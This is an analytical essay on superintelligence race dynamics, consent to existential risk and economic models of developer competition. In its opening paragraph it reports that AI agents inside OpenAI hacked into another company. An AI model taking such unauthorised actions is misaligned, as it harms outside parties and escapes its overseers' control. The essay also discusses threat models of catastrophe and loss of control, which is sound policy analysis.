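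This plan assumes that all the danger from AI arises at deployment. That is doubtful because in the summer of 2026, agents that were still inside OpenAI hacked into another company. If a finished but undeployed system is itself dangerous, hurrying to build one is a worse idea than it appears in the model. Bostrom doesn't claim that his results imply any particular policy, and he lists many ways an attempt to pause could backfire.

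### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom's biggest omission is future people. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, finds this striking because Bostrom's earlier work helped found the view that the far future matters enormously. Häggström suspects that leaving future people out lets Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion as just the result of one perspective. Bostrom says openly that he leaves them out, and he defers the perspective that includes them to later work. He also mentions his 2003 paper, which showed that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce existential risk.

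Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that without superintelligence humanity would last another million years at its present size. For each person alive today, that is a million further years of human life. If those years count in full, launching now is better than never launching when

(1 − p) × (1,400 + 1,000,000) > 40 + 1,000,000,

and the limit falls from 97% to about 0.14%. If future years count for only a tenth as much, it is still only 1.3%. A supporter of an early launch could answer that superintelligence would improve the distant future too. If it doubled the value of that future, the limit would return to about 50%. But a humanity with a million years ahead of it could also wait a century for safer methods and lose very little.

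The calculation also treats death as the worst outcome, but a failed launch might instead leave people alive in lasting misery or servitude. If there is a 5% chance of this, and it would be as bad as 1,400 healthy years are good, the highest acceptable chance of extinction falls from 97% to 87%. If it would be ten times as bad, the limit falls to 42%. Nobody knows how likely such an outcome is or how to weigh it, but a small chance of it can matter as much as a large chance of extinction.

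Häggström's other main complaint is that people want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves. He guesses, without survey evidence, that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another. An old woman may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while a young man may want an earlier one for his parents', and Bostrom expects these wishes roughly to cancel out. That argument covers relatives who are already alive, but the model still leaves out the wish for descendants not yet born, or simply for humanity to continue.

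We can't express that last wish with averages. Suppose 8 billion people each faced a separate 10% risk of death. About 800 million would die and the rest would survive. If everyone instead shared a single 10% risk, the average number of deaths would be the same, but there would be a 10% chance that everyone died. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may accept more risk of their own death than humanity should accept of extinction, because the species can replace individuals by having children. They cite research in evolutionary economics that finds evolution should favour more caution about shared risks than about separate ones.

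### Two people and one launch

A planner's single figure also leaves out differences between the people it covers. One is age, as with the man of 75 and his granddaughter. Bostrom adds that people who are sick or poor have less to lose, so, other things being equal, they should want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

Ruth and Daniel are invented examples. Ruth is 68, poor and seriously ill. She can expect five more years, each about half as good to her as a healthy year. Daniel is 30, healthy and well off, and can expect another 55 good years. Both discount the future by 3% a year, and both would get Bostrom's 1,400 years in good health if the launch succeeded.

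After discounting, Ruth's present prospects are worth 2.2 healthy years and Daniel's 20.8, while success would be worth 32.6 to either. If the choice is now or never, Ruth should accept a p of up to 93% and Daniel up to 36%. If Daniel also cares about his descendants and values humanity's survival as much as 100 more such years for himself, his limit drops to 9%.

If they can wait, they also disagree about the date. Suppose p starts at 40% and falls by a tenth of its level each year. Ruth's best date is today. Daniel, thinking only of his own life, would do best to wait about 12 years, until p is close to 11%. Ruth has only about a 9% chance of living that long.

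Some theories of justice would favour Ruth. On a prioritarian view, a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, and Bostrom argues that this supports an earlier launch. On an opposing view, a life is more or less complete at about 70, so Ruth, unlike Daniel, has already had her share. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

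Adding up people's gains and losses can hide the conflict between them. Suppose a village has one Ruth and nine Daniels who care only about their own lives, and a launch today has a p of 40%. On average, Ruth gains the equivalent of 17.4 years and each Daniel loses 1.2. The village gains about 0.6 years per person, so the planner would approve the launch, although nine of the ten villagers would refuse it. We can't settle by arithmetic whether a good average justifies overriding them, because that is a question about consent.

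No one is likely to ask Ruth or Daniel. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to decide, and they think these people's careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for existential risk. Competition might also make them feel forced to go ahead. In Growiec and Prettner's model, replacing a planner whose θ is 1.5 with one whose θ is 1 raises the acceptable p from 0.28% to 45%.

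## Imposing a risk of death on people who have not agreed

Nine of the ten villagers would refuse the launch that a planner approved on their behalf. Many people think their refusal should stop the launch, because nobody may gamble with other people's lives without asking them. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, makes this complaint about AI companies. He says in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK".

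Written out in full, the argument against private bets has four premises:

1. An existential-scale bet exposes everyone to a serious chance of death.
2. Most of these people have not consented to it.
3. Nobody can compensate them if it goes wrong.
4. Nobody may expose others to such a danger without their consent, or the permission of an authority that can answer for them.

If all four are true, a company must not decide on its own to take the bet, even when people would gain from it on average.

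### Which risks count as serious

Almost everything people do puts someone else in a little danger. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson reports in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that proposed thresholds for a risk of death too small to worry about are most often 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and rarely above 1 in 10,000. He adds that people's acceptance of risks at these levels doesn't prove that they should accept them.

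The 10% that Geoffrey Hinton considers not unreasonable is a thousand times the highest of these limits. Even a p of 0.1% is ten times that limit, so the argument doesn't depend on the most alarming estimates. A developer who denies that its next model is a serious risk needs grounds for believing that p is below about 1 in 10,000.

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked on safety teams at OpenAI for three years, considers what evidence could justify imposing such a risk. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists on the American bomb project feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end all life. Their calculations showed that it would not. Saunders could have accepted the test on that evidence, but thinks a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending all life would probably have been too high. He doubts that evidence of an AI system's safety can be as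 solid as nuclear physics. Extensive tests that look for danger and fail to find it are weaker evidence, and a general impression that a system is harmless is the weakest.

Outsiders may also reasonably doubt experts' low estimate of a risk. In one of Hansson's examples, a man opens a revolver, checks it carefully and says he knows it is empty. If someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can sensibly refuse, because people need to be more certain when the stakes are higher.

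Small risks also add up. Robert Nozick, an American libertarian philosopher, pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that many acts can each be too safe to frighten anyone but dangerous together. If five developers each train ten models, and every model carries an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 4.9%. Nozick thought it too strict to ban all such acts, but then some central body must choose which ones to allow.

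### Whether anyone has agreed

Some people have accepted the risk, including employees and investors who understand it. A chatbot's users have agreed to its terms of service, but that is hardly agreeing that a later model may kill them. People who stop using the product are no safer.

Nozick pictures a boundary around each person that others may not cross, though "voluntary consent opens the border for crossings". He would sometimes allow a crossing without consent if asking first is impossible or extremely difficult, for instance because the person is deep in a jungle or has taken a vow of silence. This exception does not cover people who refuse. Asking all 8 billion people would be very hard, but asking many of them is easy, and some have already said no.

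Hansson objects to relying on hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if they thought about it properly. He argues that reasonable people have no single rule for weighing risks, so nobody can work out what they would all accept. The calculations for superintelligence support him. Moderate changes to the assumptions moved an average person's limit from 97% to 35%, and Ruth and Daniel disagreed even when they shared the same assumptions. Whoever chooses the assumptions can get almost any "consent" he likes. Doctors do rely on hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious accident victim, but their guess stops counting once the patient wakes up and refuses.

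### Paying people for the danger

Nozick considers three rules for a risky act. Society can prohibit the act and punish it even if no one is hurt. It can allow the act as long as the person responsible pays whoever is harmed. Or it can require him to pay everyone exposed to the risk, harmed or not.

Victims of extinction cannot be compensated afterwards. For ordinary deaths, Nozick suggests that a person could sell the right to any future compensation for his death to a company that buys many such rights, and spend the money while still alive. But extinction would destroy both the company and the developer that owed the compensation, so the rights would be worth nothing.

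That leaves payment in advance, which Nozick suggests may be the next best option when nothing can make up for a death. At the earlier value of $1.5 million per life, compensating each person for a 1% risk would cost $15,000, or $120 trillion for everyone. The company in the main example would make only $20 trillion if it succeeded.

Nozick also doubts that such a payment would be fair. If it merely leaves people no worse off, the payer keeps the entire benefit of the deal. A fairer price would be the one people would have agreed to beforehand, and the best way to find it is to negotiate with them. Compensating people in advance can make a risk fairer, but they still need to be asked, because some would refuse at any price.

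Nozick's other reason for prohibiting some acts is that they cause fear. A man may envy a neighbour who received $2,000 for a broken arm, but if a stranger tells him "I may break your arm in the next month" and promises the same sum, he will spend the month afraid. Paying only those whose arms are broken does not compensate the others who were afraid. Fear of AI is widespread. In a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from its growth, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

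But Nozick admits that people who grow up with a danger might learn to tolerate it, which would make the argument from fear much weaker. Their chance of being killed would stay the same, so fear cannot be the main objection to a bet that could end humanity.

### Cars, factories and a fair exchange of risks

Drivers endanger pedestrians, and airlines endanger people on the ground, without asking their permission. If that is acceptable, why does an AI developer need consent to endanger people?

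Hansson's answer begins with a right not to be put at risk by others, which holds unless something outweighs it. He then looks for what could outweigh it, and improves the rule step by step:

- A greater benefit to anyone at all is too little to ask. It would let a factory endanger its neighbours because customers elsewhere get cheaper goods.
- A greater benefit to the person at risk is too much to ask. She gains nothing from a particular stranger's driving, so she could stop him, and everyone else could stop her.
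- A trade of the same risk permits driving, because each person may drive in return for letting others drive. But it excludes less direct exchanges. A woman might live beside a factory whose product she never uses, while people beside another factory bear the risk of making something she does use.
- A social system of risks that benefits her overall permits such exchanges. But it would also permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

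Hansson therefore concludes that people may impose a risk on someone only if society shares out risks fairly and she gains from the arrangement as a whole. This condition explains, without appealing to consent, why driving is usually acceptable.

Bets that could end humanity fit the rule badly. Daniel can endanger other drivers as they endanger him, but he has no comparable risk to trade with an AI company. On the assumptions used earlier, his limit was a p of 36%, so a launch at 10% would still benefit him if he actually received the longer life. He would also be entitled to a fair share of the gains. At 40%, the launch would fail Hansson's test even if it benefited Ruth or raised average life expectancy, because the developer would have to justify the risk to Daniel himself.

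The legal philosopher Charles Fried similarly defended everyday risks, suggesting that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death. Nozick pointed out in reply that a child killed by such a risk never gets the chance to impose any in return. The same unfairness would affect nearly everyone in a bet that could end humanity, since only a few people are ever in a position to make one.

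### Judging a risk before or after the outcome

Contractualists hold that an act is right if we can justify it to each person affected. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon asked whether others could reasonably reject our grounds for acting, as Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. When an act imposes a risk, the answer can depend on whether people judge the act before or after they know who gets hurt.

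Suppose that a vaccine spares a million people a week of fever but kills one of them, and nobody knows in advance which one. Each person faces a tiny risk and gets a useful benefit, so nobody has much reason to object. But once the person has died, his objection to the vaccine looks far stronger than the objection the others could have made to a week of fever.

*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the resulting dilemma. If people may object on the basis of what actually happens, most public policy becomes hard to justify, because nearly all of it harms someone. If they may object only on the basis of what they could expect, contractualism begins to resemble the cost-benefit analysis it was supposed to replace. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that judging risks beforehand does not explain why the victims of useful but risky activities deserve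 compensation. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risk they had to live with.

Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends judging a policy by what each person can expect from it before the outcome is known. On his view, the right policy is the one that satisfies the strongest individual claim. Small claims from many people don't add up to outweigh one large claim, which protects individuals from being seriously harmed to give many others trivial benefits.

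In the village, however, this principle, taken alone, oddly favours the launch. With p at 40%, Ruth stands to gain far more from a launch than any one Daniel stands to lose, so her claim is the strongest. The same would be true if there were a million Daniels, even though the launch would then be much worse on average. Judging only by the worst outcome has the opposite problem, because it forbids too much. If the loss of everyone's life counted in full however unlikely it was, a p of one in a billion would be enough to forbid a bet, and hardly any flight would be allowed.

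Contractualists therefore do not agree on a limit for p, but they do agree that a developer must justify the risk to each person, and that a large total benefit cannot replace that justification.

### If consent matters only through its effects

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, so for them consent matters only if asking for it leads to better results. The planners who weighed growth and longer life against extinction reasoned this way.

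Hansson tests this approach with a gas leak at a chemical plant. If the manager sends in the only repairman who can fix it, the repairman has a 90% chance of dying. If the manager instead releases the gas outside, 10,000 neighbours each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so a planner who minimises them sends the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because sending the repairman would be unfair to him. Most people would feel differently if the repairman volunteered, but the expected deaths would be the same.

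He also questions whether averages are the right guide to a single huge event. If a seat-belt law cuts a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, it will almost certainly save about 100 lives every year, because chance evens out over many accidents. Chance can't even out this way for a nuclear war, which is not one of a long series of similar events. This removes one good reason for using averages, but anyone facing a unique decision still needs some way to compare the options.

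A consequentialist can still want consent, because people who decide alone make mistakes. Saunders notes that there were plausible consequentialist arguments for joining the atomic bomb project and for using the bombs on Japan. He prefers rules that limit the damage when the person following them is wrong. He would seek the broadest legitimate authority available, include people with no money or power at stake, and have independent reviewers check the case for going ahead. He would not go ahead if the estimated benefits were only 1.1 times the harms, because the estimates could easily be off by more than that, but he might if they were ten times the harms.

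On this view, consent is a safeguard that can be overridden in an emergency. But it is most valuable when the decision-makers have a lot to gain and nobody can correct a mistake, as with frontier AI developers.

### Refusing the bet also costs lives

Bostrom reverses the usual warning about superintelligence, saying that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", only more slowly. If superintelligence could prevent those deaths, anyone who blocks it is also deciding who dies, and hasn't asked the people affected.

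One reply is that a company that builds nothing leaves Ruth as ill as she was, while a failed launch kills Daniel, who was healthy. Most people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, and no surgeon may operate on one patient against his will to save another. Consequentialists reject this distinction. The distinction also supports a company's decision to hold back more strongly than it supports a government ban, since a ban stops people who are trying to help.

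Nozick thought that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety sometimes owe compensation to those they restrict. If society won't let a man with epilepsy drive, the people who are safer as a result should make up for his disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. But residents who stop a factory owner from using a very dangerous process owe the owner nothing. An AI developer resembles the factory owner. Ruth's position is different because she has threatened nobody and the ban may deprive her of a cure. Nozick's rule doesn't strictly cover her, but his reason for it does, and paying for research into her illness would be one way to compensate her.

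Bostrom's point also shows why requiring unanimous consent can't settle the matter. Hansson notes that if everyone had a veto, people could block their neighbours' cars and coal fires, and society would come to a standstill. With superintelligence, a unanimity rule doesn't even determine what to do until everyone agrees. If Daniel can veto a launch because it might kill him, Ruth can ask for a veto on waiting because waiting will kill her.

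### Who may sign for the patient

Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery is meant to show that a large immediate risk can be worth taking, but it doesn't address who must consent to the risk. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) recommends first identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides, and then looking for combinations of these roles that cause ethical problems. In ordinary surgery, the patient has all three roles, because the surgeon may recommend the operation but the patient decides whether to consent.

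Superintelligence could put all 8 billion people at risk at once. People can accept that risk for themselves, but a developer would have no way to expose only those who agreed. The head of a developer shares the risk, which gives him a reason to be careful but no right to consent for others. Even parents, who may consent to an operation on their own child if it is in the child's interest, may not consent for the neighbors' children.

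No individual can consent on behalf of everyone, so any permission has to come from a collective decision. Democratic authorisation differs from consent because it can bind people who voted against it, whereas a person who consents gives up only their own grounds for complaint. Governments already rely on such authorisation to expose people to danger when they set speed limits or send conscripts to war. They can claim the authority to do so because voters can remove them, courts can protect minorities and a later parliament can change the rule.

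If a bet that could end humanity fails, voters cannot punish whoever approved it, and no parliament can reverse it. A narrow majority therefore has less authority to approve such a bet than to set a speed limit. Three groups also have no vote in the country where the decision is made.

**Foreigners.** Americans make up about 4% of humanity. If all of them voted for a launch, the other 96% of the people at risk would still have had no say. An American who loses the vote had an equal voice and may win next time, but a farmer in Kenya can't vote in this decision or the next one. His government could agree on his behalf through a treaty, to the extent that it represents him. Saunders also thinks that people outside the United States should ideally take part when a risk faces the whole world.

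**Children.** Parents and governments can decide for children, but only if they put the children's interests first, and these can differ from the voters' interests. On the assumptions used for Ruth and Daniel, a child with 70 healthy years ahead should accept a p of at most about 31%, compared with 93% for Ruth.

**People not yet born** cannot give consent, so requiring it would rule out every lasting decision, including the decision to have children. Some philosophers argue that extinction does not wrong people who will never exist. Even if they are right, a permanent loss of control could leave later generations living under conditions they never chose and cannot change. A government can act as their trustee, but a trustee can hardly justify risking everything the beneficiaries will ever own.

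One country's voters can therefore authorise a risk to themselves and, with some care, to their children, but they can't authorise one for the rest of the world.

Developers could reply that elected governments seem to have given tacit permission, since they know about the danger and let developers continue. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But failing to forbid a risk authorises it less strongly than approving it does, because no official has to state how large a risk he accepts and defend that figure to voters. In the Associated Press-NORC poll described in the article, 67% of American adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

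### What people say when asked

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, among the first signatories. Tens of thousands of people have since signed.

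Of the two conditions, scientific consensus would lower p, or at least the uncertainty about it, while public buy-in would provide permission. A system that scientists considered safe would still need public buy-in. The statement doesn't specify whose public counts, how large a majority is needed or how to measure support.

At about the same time, the Future of Life Institute released a survey of 2,000 American adults. According to its summary (2025), 64% thought superhuman AI should wait for proof that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That goes too far, because someone can want regulation and still want superintelligence soon. The institute also campaigns on the issue, so polls by others are a useful check.

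Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) surveyed 1,509 American adults in summer 2025. The question described a proposal by some experts for a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. Of the respondents, 67% were in favour, 16% were against and 17% were unsure. Mentioning experts may have increased support, and the question did not mention any downside of pausing.

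Opinion is more mixed when a poll mentions the costs. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults in September 2026 for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Respondents generally preferred to slow down, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. The United States can slow down and still stay ahead only if China slows down too or is far enough behind.

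Support can also be high for a ban that covers only the most dangerous systems. In the same month, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal to pause advanced AI until a new regulator is in place and to prohibit superintelligence permanently. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported it, including majorities of both Republicans and Democrats, and 25% opposed it.

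These surveys are good evidence that Americans have not quietly agreed to the bet, and they give legislators a reason to act. They are much weaker evidence of which bet, if any, people would accept. None of the questions gave a figure for p or described what success would bring, and some of those who want a pause may be thinking mainly of their jobs. The surveys also covered only Americans.

Polls cannot authorise anything. The 67% in Verasight's survey did not enact a pause, and a future poll with 67% in favour of a launch would not entitle a company to go ahead. People who respond to a poll have not debated the question or heard the other side, and nobody has to act on their answers or is accountable for the result.

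## How competition between developers changes the bet

The thresholds so far assume that if a developer declines a bet, nobody else takes it. But when a developer with rivals holds back, a competitor may take much the same bet and collect the prize. Economists who have modelled this mostly conclude that rivalry makes the bet more dangerous. They disagree about how much one careful developer can achieve and about whether publishing research would help.

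### Skill, precautions and the wish to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave one of the first formal models of a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). A team's score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

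In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is called enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

In the simplest case, no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. Say n teams all take precautions s, and one of them considers cutting its own by a tiny amount ε. This raises its chance of finishing first by ε/μ. Finishing first instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s either way and the team gains e if the AI is its own. But the team already had a 1 in n chance of finishing first, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

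s × e / μ = 1 / n, which means s = μ / (en).

If that comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − s. That chance rises with the number of teams, because a team that expects to win less often has less to lose by taking fewer precautions.

The table applies the paper's formulas with μ set to 2, so the range of skill counts twice as much as the range of precautions.

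| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows anyone's skill | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Competition is safest when no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks because it is unlikely to win otherwise. When every team's skill is public, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to the point where the rival would gain nothing by cutting its own further. A leader that is far ahead can be careful without losing the race.

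Shared stakes lower the risk because teams that can accept a rival's success have less reason to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. They also found one case in which having more teams is safer. If skill matters a great deal (μ = 5), e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own skill, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

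In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, more of it goes into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though the expected losses from building AGI exceed the expected gains. In a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

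Extra resources always bring AGI closer. They also make it more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical number. With few firms, they can make it safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few enough developers.

### A month of delay, for one developer and for all

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) calculates how much slower developers would go under a common rule, a limit on speed or risk that binds all of them. The paper studies the period from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, each of three developers chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research,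 and the rest serves customers. If all three use half their computing power for capability research, the period lasts 18 months.

In Gan's figures, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. A slower developer has more time for this research, so it reaches each stage better prepared, but it also spends more months exposed to danger from the systems it already has. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period to get the cumulative hazard, H. The chance of survival is exp(−H), so p = 1 − exp(−H), and p is 75% when H is about 1.39.

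The value of a month, V, is how much one more month of delay lowers H. Formally, V is the hazard that a small increase in capability research adds, divided by the months it saves. If V is 1% a month, another month lowers H by 0.01, which multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.01.

Under a common rule, another month of delay has one benefit and one cost to the companies. Their chance of surviving to enjoy their profits rises by V, and the profits arrive a month later, which costs them the monthly discount rate r. Everyone slows down together, so nobody's chance of winning changes. The month is worth accepting if

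V ≥ r.

Competition gives a developer less reason to wait. If N developers each produce an equal share of the danger, one that waits alone lowers the total hazard by only V/N. It still bears r, and it also falls behind its rivals.

To measure that loss, let Π be the prize for commercial leadership and B the business that every developer keeps if there is no catastrophe. The number κ describes how much a head start matters. When all are level, each has a 1/N chance of the prize, and a month's delay lowers that chance by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). A developer can expect Π/N + B in total. As a proportion of that, the lost chance of the prize costs κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value, Π/(Π + NB). The developer therefore accepts another month only if

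V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. With this κ, a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The hurdle for a racing developer is then

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%,

or about 8.3% a month, against 0.25% under a common rule.

When p is 75%, the chance of survival is 25%. If all three developers waited another month, it would rise to about 27%. If one developer waited alone, it would rise only to about 25.7%, and that developer would profit later and have a smaller chance of winning the prize, so none of them waits.

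| Case in Gan's main calibration | Computing power on capability research | Length of the stretch | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, head start worth nothing | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
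| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06% can still be a lot of computing power. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so after 69 months each developer has nearly 3,000 times as much as at the start, and 0.06% of that is more than its entire starting amount. Governments may not be willing to wait almost six years, and a rule that allows only a year's delay achieves much less.

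Developers race in this model because a head start helps to win the prize and because each developer counts only a third of the danger its own research adds. Removing either cause would slow the race a great deal. If a head start no longer helped, p would fall from 75% to 12%. If it still helped but each developer had to count all the danger it adds, p would fall to 33%.

### Where Gan's numbers come from

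These figures describe a scenario rather than a forecast. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then chooses the κ that would produce that split. The 8.3% therefore measures how strongly the prize must motivate companies for them to race that hard, and is not evidence that they do.

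Gan also fits the model to a p of 25% when developers race, which is close to some forecasters' estimates. A racing developer's hurdle is then 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule, which lowers p to 3.8%. In this version, making developers count the danger they add slows them more than removing the prize does. With a p below about 12%, impatience and the uncounted danger would be enough to make developers race this hard, even without a prize.

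The case for slowing down depends on whether waiting makes AI safer. If developers learned nothing from safety research, a slower pace would only lengthen their exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow them down. Gan also makes the optimistic assumption that the danger ends once AI surpasses all human scientists.

The model includes only the companies' own losses, so it leaves out the deaths of 8 billion people. The common rule maximises the developers' joint profit, and they slow down because a catastrophe would destroy their businesses. Gan also leaves out what customers gain from better AI and the people who would die waiting for a cure.

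Those deaths would strengthen the case for speed, but probably not enough to justify the race. Bostrom puts the average person's chance of dying during a year of delay at 2.5%, or about 0.2% a month. Adding this to the common rule's 0.25% gives a hurdle of a little under 0.5%, still far below 8.3%.

### More developers, or one that slows down

Adding a developer raises the hurdle for all of them, because each then produces a smaller share of the total danger and has one more rival to take the prize from. In Gan's main calibration, the hurdle is 5.0% a month with two developers, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. These figures assume that the total danger at a given pace stays the same however many developers there are. If each new developer instead adds its own danger, developers may choose to go more slowly as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates,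 up to five developers.

Unilateral restraint means slowing down while rivals remain free to choose their own pace. If one of the three developers adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and p falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. Most of the improvement comes from the careful developer's own slowdown, since p would have fallen to about 61% even if its rivals had not slowed.

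When one developer slows down, its rivals don't always follow. In Gan's model, they follow a slight slowdown only if the prize is large compared with the business each keeps anyway. If the prize is small, they speed up. The model's main calibration lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, so a slight slowdown by one developer doesn't change the others' pace. By contrast, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a firm that can convincingly commit to a slower pace leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. The commitment has to be convincing because rivals have no reason to respond to a promise the firm can quietly break.

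Spending more on safety lowers p less while developers are racing than it would under a common rule. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25% but kept racing, they would spend all their remaining computing power on capability research, and p would fall only to 54%. Under a common rule, the same safety spending would lower p to 4%. Gan therefore finds that the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, would not slow the race.

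### Publishing everything

In Gan's model, the race disappears if every developer immediately publishes all its capability research, because no developer can win the prize by getting ahead. Each developer's discoveries also advance all the others' systems, which makes everyone's systems more dangerous. With N developers, one that does more research brings the common arrival date forward and raises the common hazard, each by 1/N as much as a joint effort would. The N cancels out, so the developer accepts another month of delay whenever V ≥ r, the same condition as under a common rule.

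In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that publishing source code and scientific results would probably make the race closer. If all developers have the same methods, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be near the front. If it takes six months to make a working AI controllable, a developer with a year's lead can take that time and stay ahead, but one with many close rivals would lose its lead, and at least one of those rivals would probably go ahead without the safeguards. A close race also rules out safety methods that make an AI less capable, for example by making it run a hundred times slower.

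Gan and Bostrom differ over whether anyone can take the last step alone. In Gan's ideal case, no developer can withhold a discovery and no newcomer can join, so nobody can overtake those who pause. In Bostrom's scenario, anyone with enough computers can add a final insight to what others have published. Gan acknowledges that, in practice, publication comes late, leaves out private research and reaches foreign rivals.

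Bostrom's account is closer to how companies publish in practice, while Gan's result applies better to a joint project whose members hide nothing from each other. Bostrom favours more openness about safety methods and goals, which lets outsiders help and check without giving rivals a faster route to powerful AI.

### Racing towards a shared disaster

Tan argues that developers will keep racing even when the disaster would be bad enough to kill them too. In his two-player race, a catastrophe harms both players equally, whoever causes it. Under some conditions, which he calls the "suicide region", both still deploy even though each expects to lose on average.

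In a simplified example with invented figures, two developers can each deploy an AI that has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Success is worth 10 to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other, and each loses 100 in a catastrophe. One developer is certain that its rival is about to deploy.

- If it waits, it expects 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 100 = −50.
- If it deploys first, it expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45.

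Deploying is a terrible choice, but waiting is worse. If the catastrophe were a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the expected result would be −500 for waiting and −495 for deploying, so deploying would still be better by 5. The disaster adds the same expected loss to both choices, so its size doesn't affect which is better. A bigger disaster makes the bet worse for everyone without making either developer more careful, so the suicide region grows. Similarly, Tan doesn't expect smaller AI disasters to slow the race, because there would still be a prize for being first.

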